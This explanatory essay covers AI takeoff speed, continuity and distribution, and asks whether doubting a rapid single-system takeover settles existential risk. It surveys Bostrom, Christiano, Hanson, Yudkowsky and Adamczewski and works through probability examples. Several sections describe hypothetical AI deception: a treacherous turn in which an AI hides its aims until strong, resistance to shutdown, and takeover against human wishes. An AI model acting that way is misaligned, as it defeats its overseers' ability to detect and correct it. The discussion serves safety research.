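# AI takeoff speed, distribution and existential risk: why doubting a rapid takeover does not settle the risk

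## What takeoff speed, distribution and existential risk mean

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how long that period would last, how smooth progress would be, and whether one AI system or many would end up in the lead. The disagreement matters to the study of AI risk because the best-known early accounts of an AI catastrophe involved a single system that improves itself within days and then overpowers everyone else. Many people find that story implausible, and some of them conclude that AI poses no existential risk because it cannot quickly dominate the world.

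Most of the words in that sentence have more than one meaning. "Quickly" can refer to calendar time or to a break with earlier trends. "AI" can mean one system or all AI systems together. "Dominate" may mean having a crushing lead over every rival, or only that humans lose control. "Existential risk" is a technical term that covers more than extinction.

### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how long the takeoff lasts in calendar time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary, measured it from roughly human-level machine intelligence to a strong form of superintelligence. A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains; the strong form also far exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his three bands: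 a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

The same guide sets out Bostrom's model of what determines the pace:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The rate at which a system's intelligence grows is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, how hard the system is to improve. While humans do all the work, optimization power changes slowly. Once AI systems do much of it, optimization power grows as the systems become more capable. If it is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, growth is slower. Rapid growth driven by AI systems improving AI is called an intelligence explosion, or often "foom" in older debates. The mathematician I.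 J. Good described the idea in 1965, and Bostrom used it to argue that one project might leave all others behind.

His threshold for superintelligence is ambiguous. It may be humanity's combined ability on some fixed date, in which case many rival systems can cross it. Or it may rise as rivals improve, in which case a system with capable rivals might never count as superintelligent, however able it became. On the second reading, what looks like a measure of time also depends on how many systems are in the lead.

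Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one, because somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that version will already transform the world. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. At growth of 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an economic upheaval without modern precedent. The test does not apply if output never doubles within a year.

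Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied a general version of this test to history. He looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier in four times as many. He found two apparent cases, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the start of agriculture, where the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution is not among them, so it was slow by Christiano's standard.

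The term "slow takeoff" misleads some people into picturing a distant, leisurely future. In Christiano's slow takeoff, AI has large effects earlier, because weaker systems are already changing the economy before the strongest ones exist. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead of "slow" and "fast".

Christiano's test and Bostrom's bands also measure different things. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds* distinguish capabilities takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves around and beyond human level, from impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly its effects on the world grow. Bostrom's bands measure capabilities takeoff speed, while Christiano's test measures only the part of AI's impact that shows up in economic output.

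Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through the test line by line in a written exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI catastrophe, objected that the test barely covered his own forecast. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He accepted that this would be a fast takeoff under the test if an AI consuming the solar system counts as a doubling of output, but growth statistics would have given no sign of it beforehand.

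In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo made a broader case against relying on GDP, the standard measure of economic output. He argued that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that this could come years before or after growth speeds up. In one of his scenarios, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of its thinking. The system is clever enough to neutralize the people who would have restrained it, but too expensive to transform the economy. World output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow by the GDP test, even though the point of no return has already passed.

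The test can also classify a development as "fast" when it has no sudden step, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI produces a thousandth of world output and its output quadruples every year, while the rest of the economy grows at 3% a year. Total output begins its first one-year doubling after about four and a half years. It is then only about 70% above its starting level, so no four-year doubling has taken place, and the takeoff counts as "fast" even though AI output grew at the same rate throughout.

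### Continuity

That example depends on continuity, which is whether progress follows earlier trends or makes a jump that breaks them. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would lead one to expect. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as humans at most or all intellectual tasks.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress, at the past rate, gained at once. If a score has been rising by ten points a year and a new system adds fifty in one step, the jump is five years. AI Impacts found no convincing argument that large jumps are more likely in AI than in technology generally, where they are very rare, but it left the question open.

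A continuous takeoff can still be fast. Generative adversarial networks, a technique for making images, produced crude black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. Each project used more computing power and improved only a little on the one before, but the whole change took about four years. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay about a forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares a continuous takeoff to Mount Everest, where each point on the slope is only slightly higher than the one beside it but skiing down would still be dangerous. Davidson estimated about three years from AI able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Many institutions would experience that as very fast. A discontinuous takeoff can also be slow, because a single breakthrough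 could carry AI to human level decades ahead of trend, after which further progress might take a century.

Whether something counts as a jump depends on the trend one extends. A forecaster in 1800 who projected the pace of the previous hundred years would have badly underestimated the next hundred. It also depends on the quantity one measures. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that some precursor nearly always exists but denied that its effects must be nearly as large. He said that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contained little new technology compared with earlier AI but still broke the trend in playing strength. That reading is disputable, because an extrapolation Hiroshi Yamashita made in 2011 missed the date of superhuman Go by only about a year.

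In his other example, an AI system has reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators, and reason to act once it can hide everything. A small, continuous gain in ability could therefore change its behaviour abruptly. So anyone who claims that AI progress is continuous needs to specify whether they mean the underlying technology, test scores, economic output, or what the systems do.

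### Distribution

Distribution is how evenly AI capability is spread among systems, developers and states during the takeoff. The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar", or "local" and "global", usually describe distribution. Writers often treat it as part of speed, since a project that gains superintelligence over a weekend leaves its rivals no time to respond. Kokotajlo separates the two in his critique of GDP. He lists several things people hope for from a slow takeoff, including small failures that serve as warnings, widespread alarm about AI, a diversity of AI systems, and progress spread over many projects. He accepts that the world may get some of these without the others.

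A slow takeoff can still leave power highly concentrated. Rifles became more accurate only gradually, yet the industrial countries that could manufacture them gained a large military advantage over those that could not. Small differences in growth rates can also compound into a large gap. If two states start level and one expands its AI capability by 20% a year while the other expands by 10%, after thirty years the first will have more than thirteen times the capability of the second, without a sudden jump at any point.

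A fast takeoff can also leave capability widely distributed. The economist Robin Hanson, a prominent critic of the idea that one AI project will outpace the rest of the world, still expected machine intelligence to make the economy double every few months. He expected many competing projects and firms to trade with one another and grow together. We therefore can't tell from the growth rate alone whether one company controls the machines or ten thousand do.

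### Control, misalignment and existential catastrophe

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. The holder might be an AI system, or a government or company whose AI systems obey it. An AI takeover happens when one or more AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. A dictator who conquered the world with obedient AI systems would have a decisive strategic advantage, but that would not be an AI takeover. A group of AI systems could also take control together even if none of them could have done so alone. Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent for conquest by rivals, because the empires fought one another while they conquered. He adds that by 1700 they already ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, well before world economic growth picked up.

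An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Such a system may be too weak to do serious harm, and a dictator's AI systems could do serious harm while doing what the dictator intends. Most arguments that AI could take over depend on both misalignment and enough capability, in one system or in many, to overcome resistance.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the risk of one. Bostrom's definition has the same two parts, the premature end of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its prospects for a desirable future. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* examines, is the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. Ord did not mean to exclude animals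 or any beings that might succeed humans.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguished three forms of existential catastrophe. They are extinction, in which no humans are left; unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive without civilization and cannot rebuild it; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization continues but is locked into a form with little or no value. Permanence separates all three from ordinary disasters, so a war that sets the world back two centuries is not an existential catastrophe if the world recovers.

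Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, first defines existential catastrophe as human extinction, then repeatedly revises the definition. Humanity will die out eventually under any scenario, so only premature extinction can count. Replacement by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe either, if the successors are intelligent, can feel, and live well. Even the revised definition misses cases that worry analysts just as much. In one of Greaves's examples, an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery. In another, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilization never returns.

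She therefore turned to definitions based on lost value or lost potential. But if such a definition depends on how the future actually turns out, someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be sure that an existential catastrophe had occurred, because they could not be sure that the takeover was permanent. Existential risk is easier to assess, because it only requires judging how likely such an outcome is.

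These definitions set no condition on speed or the number of AI systems involved, and they don't require an AI system to hold power. A loss qualifies if it is permanent and large enough, whether it takes an afternoon or a century, and does not qualify if people recover from it. In Greaves's examples, the regime has human rulers and the nuclear war could begin between states of roughly equal strength. Gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, would also qualify if the loss became permanent and humanity lost most of its potential.

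## Why the early argument for AI risk relied on a sudden jump

An existential catastrophe can be slow, so takeoff speed matters to existential risk only if particular arguments for the risk depend on it. In the most detailed early argument, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single AI system quickly pulls far ahead of everyone else, and several later steps depend on that lead. Critics often call this a "jump", although parts of the argument need only very fast growth, not a break with earlier trends.

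### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008

The dispute over whether one system could pull ahead is older than Bostrom's book. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which were later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose founders have found a set of tools useful for improving one another. They plan to keep the improvements to themselves until their costs are so low that they can dominate most industries. Hanson accepted that tools improve one another and that this contributes to growth. But he said that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

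Hanson compared the UberTool plan to the work of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Hanson thought Engelbart's project was close to an ideal test of the plan, since the team had a long head start on a very general technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool requires thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

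Hanson therefore expected growth that many people would share. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares his view to the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and each invention gave other inventors something to build on.

Yudkowsky replied that some competitors can feed their own output back into themselves much faster than others. He called this "recursivity". Engelbart's tools helped his team but left their brains unchanged, whereas an AI system that redesigned itself would improve its own ability to redesign. Yudkowsky thought that this feedback, along with the tendency of early wins to make later wins easier, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He preferred animal and human brains as precedents and thought farming set too low a standard. He also suggested that an AI that seized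 the internet's poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs.

Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about such a system, because his tools never did the research themselves. Human evolution is also an imperfect precedent, because other apes could not copy our brains, whereas a rival company may be able to copy an AI design. Hanson thought copying mattered a lot. He granted that some innovations had produced extreme winners, and that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth. But farming and industry had spread their gains more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

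The two men also disagreed about what followed for risk. Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, such as whether quality depends on a few crucial design choices or many small ones, how much information leaks, and whether competitors own shares in each other. He advised people who feared a dominant winner to promote whatever narrowed the gap. He first called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word to describe an AI's ultimate values and behaviour, so a mind more powerful than all others could be friendly if it did not kill people or tell them what to do. He said Hanson's post was really about "local vs. global takeoff".

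Hanson reworded the sentence, and Yudkowsky then agreed that the factors helped determine how much and how soon people needed to worry about friendliness. So by 2008 they had already separated the question of who gets ahead from the question of what values the leader has. They linked the two questions by arguing that the further ahead one AI gets, the more its values matter. Their exchange leaves out the case in which many AI systems share the lead and none has values that suit humans.

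### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's argument combines claims about how AI would develop with claims about what a very capable AI system would do:

1. An AI system reaches roughly human level and is then able to improve itself, so its abilities grow rapidly.
2. It gains a decisive strategic advantage before any rival catches up.
3. Its intelligence tells us little about its goals, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
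4. Whatever its final goal, it probably has reason to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching it off, since both help with nearly any goal. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
5. While it is weak, it has reason to cooperate, so good behaviour in tests does not show that its goals are safe.
6. Its developers have probably made some mistake in specifying its goals, and they cannot correct the mistake after it takes control.

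He concluded that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion.

The first step rests on Bostrom's equation, in which growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the combined effort of the AI system, the project building it, and the rest of the world. At the "crossover", the system begins to contribute more than the other two combined.

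In one of his illustrations, outside effort is a constant *c*, and the system becomes easier to improve in proportion to its intelligence *I*. Before the system contributes much to its own design, its growth is

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*

and its ability doubles every 18 months. From the crossover, the system's own effort counts as well, so growth becomes

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*

The next doubling takes only 7.5 months. The system becomes a thousand times as capable within 17.9 months of the crossover, and the formula reaches infinity at 18 months, although physical limits would take effect before then. The curve is smooth throughout, but a thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, which would have taken 15 years at the earlier pace.

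Bostrom offered this only as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on recalcitrance. He gave several reasons to expect recalcitrance to be low around human level. For example, there might already be enough computers to run many copies of the first human-level program, and a system that learned to read well could quickly absorb the contents of the internet. But he admitted that nobody knew how hard it would be to improve the software. He concluded that a slow takeoff was possible but looked less likely than a fast or moderate one.

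### Where the argument needs a jump

While at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, Tom Adamczewski examined this reasoning in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). He traced the book's conclusion to an assumption that superintelligence would probably arrive through a discontinuous jump. In his view, the assumption supports three claims: that one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that there would probably be a "treacherous turn", and that people could not solve alignment, the problem of preventing misalignment, by trial and error. A jump does support each claim, but the claims depend on different aspects of it.

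A decisive strategic advantage requires a large gap between the leader and its rivals. Bostrom reasoned that if a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second has begun. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together. He looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, including nuclear weapons and space launches, and found that the second country followed the first by one month to five years. A lead of that length would be decisive in a fast takeoff but probably not in a slow one.

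A moderate takeoff might or might not give one project a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes while its nearest rival is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, even though the takeoff lasts a year and both projects are in it at once. He compared them to two cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens once the first rider passes the top and starts downhill. This step of the argument therefore requires sharply accelerating growth and rivals who cannot catch up by copying, but it does not require a discontinuity.

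The treacherous turn is the moment when an AI system that has behaved well while weak becomes strong enough to stop cooperating. Bostrom introduces it with a story in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book. The story begins with gradual progress over years and decades. Driverless vehicles and military drones cause occasional accidents, and engineers respond by making them smarter. The accidents become rarer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment, where it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. They release it, and it turns on them.

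According to a newsletter summary posted with Adamczewski's essay, a jump might be necessary to the argument because without one, people would presumably see weaker AI systems try to hide their aims and fail. If ability rises in small steps across many systems, some system should be willing to deceive its developers before it is good at it. A jump could skip that stage, so that the first AI to attempt deception would also be the first that could succeed.

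Bostrom's story shows how this reasonable expectation could fail. An AI system may wait until it can succeed, like the one in Yudkowsky's example that acts only once it can hide everything. The system may not be pretending at first. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do that is to be helpful and earn money. Later it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. A jump makes a warning less likely, but a treacherous turn is possible without a jump.

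Designers cannot learn by trial and error if their first serious mistake causes an existential catastrophe. Bostrom called such a failure "malignant" and noted that there can be at most one. He illustrated the difficulty with attempts to write down a safe goal. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. If its designers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Designers can keep fixing such errors on paper, but not after a system with a decisive strategic advantage has started to act on one.

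Bostrom said that calendar time matters a great deal. How long people have to learn is more important than whether progress is continuous. In a slow takeoff, people could try different approaches in turn and train new experts. In a moderate one, they could use existing institutions but would not have time to build new ones. In a fast one, the outcome would depend on preparations they had already made.

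### Adamczewski's account of the later arguments

Adamczewski described Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* as combining a focus on alignment, a discontinuity, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. He found that the arguments that had become prominent since then dropped at least one of these elements. They had also generally been treated in less detail than Bostrom's.

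Christiano and Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, dropped the discontinuity and kept the focus on alignment. In their account, companies gradually put AI systems to work throughout the economy, and if nobody has solved alignment by then, human values slowly lose their influence over what happens. According to the newsletter summary posted with Adamczewski's essay, the decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's argument depends on the gap between the most capable AI system and the next most capable, while the gradual story depends on the gap between AI systems and humans. That second gap can become enormous even if a thousand AI systems are equally capable.

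Adamczewski doubted that this was the same kind of claim about existential risk. He thought Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether the harms they described counted as existential. "Human values fade from prominence" could describe an existential catastrophe, or a world that is disappointing but still good in many ways. Anyone making the argument would have to show which of these outcomes to expect and how likely it is.

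Other writers dropped the focus on alignment as well. Adamczewski discussed their concerns that people might misuse AI, that AI might make war between great powers more likely, and that competition might gradually erode what people value. None of these depends crucially on a discontinuity, but he judged that such harms would rarely be existential in scale. According to the newsletter summary, it is also unclear why these concerns are specific to AI, since other important technologies can help dictators or upset the balance of power.

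He says only briefly that these harms are rarely existential, and his verdict is about how bad they would usually be. Such harms could still add significantly to existential risk if they are common enough. For instance, if 2% of great-power wars fought with advanced AI ended in permanent collapse, a 30% chance of such a war would add 0.6 percentage points to the risk. These figures are invented, but arguing about these dangers requires real estimates of how likely the harms are and how often they would be existential. In 2019 nobody had worked out the arguments in comparable detail.

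Not all early concerns about AI risk relied on a sudden jump. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay pointed out that some early writers worried about whether an AI system would keep the same values as it modified itself. Some newer concerns do involve a jump, or at least the expectation of one. States and companies race to build AI partly because they expect a sudden gain to reward whoever gets there first. That expectation could make a race dangerous even if it turned out to be wrong.

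Adamczewski wanted researchers to clarify which arguments motivated them, to help them decide what to work on and to avoid misunderstandings with sceptics. A sceptic who shows that a discontinuity is very unlikely has answered researchers who worry mainly about a discontinuity, but may not have answered those who worry for other reasons.

### Bostrom's chapter on many AI powers

Adamczewski's reading fits the chapter in which Bostrom argues that catastrophe is the default outcome. It fits the book as a whole less well, because Bostrom also considers multipolar outcomes, in which no single agent takes over the world.

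Bostrom began that discussion with an economy in which cheap machine substitutes for human workers appear quickly, regulation is weak, and the law protects property. Wages fall to roughly the cost of running the machines, which may be less than a person needs to live. The owners of capital, which includes the AI, receive all the income and become extremely rich, while everyone else depends on charity or redistribution. If each new AI system receives resources from a common pool, their numbers probably grow until resources run short. This could happen much faster than in a human population, because copying a program takes little time. Bostrom noted that a society could avoid this shortage by requiring parents to provide for their offspring from their own resources.

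Bostrom did not consider a world of many AI powers safe, since the harms in this account do not require one system to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But the account does not support the same conclusion as his main argument. It describes poverty, inequality and overcrowding under particular economic conditions, which people might change. Some humans remain, and some are very rich, so it is not obvious that such a world counts as an existential catastrophe.

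*Superintelligence* gives much less space to outcomes with many powers than to those with a single dominant power. A comment on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* gives two reasons for this. A world with a single power is easier to analyse, and a world with many may come under a single power within decades or centuries. If the second reason is right, evidence that no AI system will dominate soon after the takeoff does not show that none ever will. But it would take a separate argument to show that the powers are likely to merge or that one will eventually defeat the others.

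### What the argument loses without the jump

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, which maps the central argument of Bostrom's book, derives the danger of takeover from the orthogonality thesis, the instrumental convergence thesis, and the premise, called "Superpower", that an early superintelligence could bring everything on Earth, including humans, under its control. The map has no separate premise about takeoff speed or a lead over rivals, so a sudden jump can look unnecessary to the argument.

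The argument relies on a sudden jump to support its Superpower premise. A superintelligence might easily overpower the world of 2014, but its chances would be worse against governments and companies whose own AI systems were only slightly less capable. We would expect such rivals if growth is broad and gradual. Refuting the jump therefore mainly weakens the claim that a single system gains a decisive strategic advantage. To refute that claim, a critic has to show that rivals will stay close. Bostrom's example of the six-month lead shows why it is not enough to establish that progress is continuous.

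Removing the jump weakens the other two claims only partly. If many AI systems pass slowly through the relevant levels of ability, people are more likely to see failed attempts at deception, so a treacherous turn is less likely to surprise them. They also get more chances to correct mistakes. The newsletter's author, commenting on Adamczewski's essay, was not convinced that this would be enough, because an early fault might be obvious but hard to fix, and people might keep a faulty system because it was useful. Bostrom's argument depended on people having almost no opportunity to learn. Without the jump they have some, but how much it would help is a separate question.

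The claims about goals do not depend on how long the takeoff lasts or how many systems are in it. An intelligent system can still have goals that are bad for humans and reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and its designers can still make mistakes in specifying what they want. But these claims explain only why an AI system might want to take control. Bostrom relied on the jump to explain how one system could do so against everyone else. Without it, his conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome does not follow from the remaining premises.

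Showing that a jump is improbable does not rule it out. Another commenter on the essay thought that many people moved by the original argument considered a jump less than 50% likely, perhaps very unlikely, but still worth preparing for. If a jump has a 10% chance and would lead to catastrophe half the time, it contributes five percentage points of risk. If a critic lowers the chance of a jump to 1%, that contribution falls to half a percentage point. This is a large reduction, but the remaining risk may still matter when the possible loss is the whole human future.

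## Does "no quick domination" imply "no existential risk"?

Some sceptics do more than call a jump improbable. They reason from "no AI system will quickly dominate the world" to "AI poses no existential risk". They seldom write out the steps in between, but the reasoning needs something like the following:

1. An AI existential catastrophe requires an AI takeover.
2. An AI takeover requires one system to rise quickly above all others.
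3. No system will rise in that way.
4. Therefore, AI poses no existential risk.

If the first three claims are true, the fourth must be too. Sceptics usually argue for premise 3. They may say that AI becomes harder to improve as it gets better, or that ideas leak to rivals too quickly for one project to stay far ahead. These are claims about technology and economics, so someone could accept them and still expect a catastrophe. The argument needs premises 1 and 2 to connect these claims to existential risk, but those premises usually go unstated.

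### The two unstated premises

Bostrom's main argument, in which a rapid rise leads to a takeover and then to catastrophe, makes both premises look natural. A sceptic who treats it as the whole case for AI risk may adopt them without noticing. But Bostrom needed to claim only that catastrophe could happen this way, so a sceptic who rejects his argument still has to claim that it could not happen any other way.

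The plausibility of premise 1 depends partly on what counts as an existential catastrophe. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose that the term should primarily mean human extinction, since most of the public debate is about extinction. This makes premise 1 easier to defend, because it excludes permanent dictatorships and other dystopias with human rulers, but it also weakens the conclusion, which no longer covers those outcomes. Even on this narrow definition, the premise is doubtful, because Swoboda and colleagues describe a route to extinction without a takeover, in which people use AI to make biological weapons.

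Premise 2 is doubtful for a different reason. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini give three ways AI systems might gain great power. They might be far more capable than people, they might be very numerous and cooperate, or people might hand them power because they are useful. Only the first resembles a rapid rise by one system.

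A sceptic need not be certain of the premises, but doubts about them add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic is 90% sure of premise 1, 90% sure of premise 2 and 98% sure of premise 3. The argument shows only that the risk is at most 22%, the sum of the three doubts. The risk may be much lower, because a false premise does not by itself cause a catastrophe. If the sceptic finds better evidence for premise 3 and becomes 99.9% sure of it, the upper limit falls only to 20.1%, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about premises 1 and 2, which were left unstated.

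### Refuting an argument and refuting its conclusion

An engineer fears that a bridge will collapse because its main cable is corroded. An inspector finds the cable sound. This refutes the engineer's argument but does not show that the bridge will stand, since the foundations may be cracked.

Bales and colleagues set out the philosopher David Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion, in which human-level AI would soon lead to AI more capable than most people, and then to AI far beyond human level. The last step relies on his "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. David Thorstad, also a philosopher, objects that Chalmers gives too little reason to believe this. Returns might diminish instead. If the first generation of self-improvement raised ability by 10%, and each later generation gained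 half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach 22%.

Bales and colleagues find neither side fully convincing. They point out that we may be able to rank levels of intelligence without being able to say how many times greater one is than another, in which case "proportionate" has no clear meaning. They also note that the thesis does not require improvement to be immediate. A 10% gain in intelligence might take years of trial and error to produce a 10% gain in design ability, so even a successful defence of the thesis would not establish a fast takeoff.

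If Thorstad is right, we lose an important reason to expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI. But AI systems near human level could still be dangerous, and people could still lose control of them. Bales and colleagues treat the danger of power-seeking AI as a separate argument, which an intelligence explosion would strengthen but which does not depend on one.

Refuting an argument can still be a good reason to worry less. If the corroded cable was the engineer's only reason to worry more about this bridge than about others, the engineer should now drop the extra worry. Similarly, people who believed in AI risk mainly because they expected one system to quickly pull ahead should lower their estimate a good deal when they stop expecting that, though less if they had several independent reasons. A good objection to Bostrom's argument also removed more of the published case for AI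 risk in 2019 than it would have after others had worked out the alternatives.

The philosopher Leonard Dung points out in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that any particular argument for catastrophe gives only a lower bound on its probability, because it covers some routes to catastrophe and leaves out others. Refuting the argument lowers that bound but doesn't change the risk from the routes it left out.

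### The inference in terms of probability

Let *F* be a rapid rise that enables one AI system to take over, and let *X* be an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Then

P(*X*) = P(*F*) P(*X* | *F*) + P(not-*F*) P(*X* | not-*F*)

P(*X* | *F*) is the probability of a catastrophe if the rapid rise happens, and P(*X* | not-*F*) is the probability of one if it does not. Objections to a rapid rise reduce P(*F*). Premises 1 and 2 together amount to claiming that P(*X* | not-*F*) is zero.

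The following numbers are invented and serve only to show how the formula works. Suppose a rapid rise has a probability of 0.2, and would lead to catastrophe half the time. Suppose also that the probability of catastrophe without one is 0.05. The total is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

Now a sceptic persuades us that a rapid rise is ten times less likely, so P(*F*) falls to 0.02. The total becomes

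0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.059

The sceptic has cut the estimated risk by more than half. Further evidence against a rapid rise can lower it only slightly, because the total cannot fall below 0.05 even if P(*F*) is zero. Catastrophes without a rapid rise now make up 83% of the total risk, up from 29% in the original estimate.

If the probability of catastrophe without a rapid rise is only 0.005, the sceptic is nearly right. The total probability falls from 0.104 to 0.0149, a reduction of 86%, and could fall as low as 0.005.

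| P(*X* \| not-*F*) | Total if P(*F*) = 0.2 | Total if P(*F*) = 0.02 | Total if P(*F*) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.059 | 0.05 |
| 0.005 | 0.104 | 0.0149 | 0.005 |

Two people can therefore agree that a rapid rise is very unlikely but disagree by a factor of ten about the risk that remains without one. Arguing more about takeoff speed will not settle that disagreement.

The examples keep P(*X* | not-*F*) fixed while P(*F*) changes, but real evidence may change both, so it matters why a sceptic doubts that there will be a rapid rise. A rapid rise might fail to happen because AI never becomes very capable, or because many projects become very capable together. Suppose that catastrophe is impossible in the first case and has a probability of 0.1 in the second. If the evidence against a rapid rise suggests that AI research will stall, we might think that only a fifth of the futures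 without such a rise contain very capable AI. P(*X* | not-*F*) is then 0.02, and with P(*F*) at 0.02 the total risk is about 3%. If the evidence suggests that rivals will copy every advance, we might put the share at four fifths, which raises the total to almost 9%.

### Why a fast takeoff need not be catastrophic

A fast takeoff does not imply a catastrophe either. If the system that gets far ahead is aligned and the people directing it have decent aims, its power may do no harm and could even protect people from other dangers. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which allows high intelligence to go with good goals as well as bad ones.

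If better alignment research lowered the probability that a rapid rise leads to catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.1, the total risk in the first set of invented numbers would fall from 0.14 to 0.06. That is almost exactly the total the sceptic reached by assuming that a rapid rise is ten times less likely. Someone can therefore expect a very fast takeoff and still think the risk is low.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon give one reason for such optimism. They argue that an AI system would threaten humanity only if it had a rich kind of intelligence that included the ability to reflect on its own goals, and that such a system would seek ethical coherence and might abandon a harmful goal. If they are right, the danger could be small however quickly AI advances. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history were intelligent in this sense and still threatened large parts of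 humanity.

Even a takeover is not always an existential catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) count three outcomes as existential catastrophes: extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of humans' ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude political control by AI systems that still leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Others may judge that humanity has lost most of its potential in such a world, but whether it has depends on what the AI systems do with their power.

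### Where "slow" and "distributed" fit among the ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from a simple argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Neither premise mentions how quickly this would happen or how many systems would be involved. They then ask how humanity might survive, and give four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
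- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI so powerful.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** AI becomes extremely powerful, and people reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy humanity.

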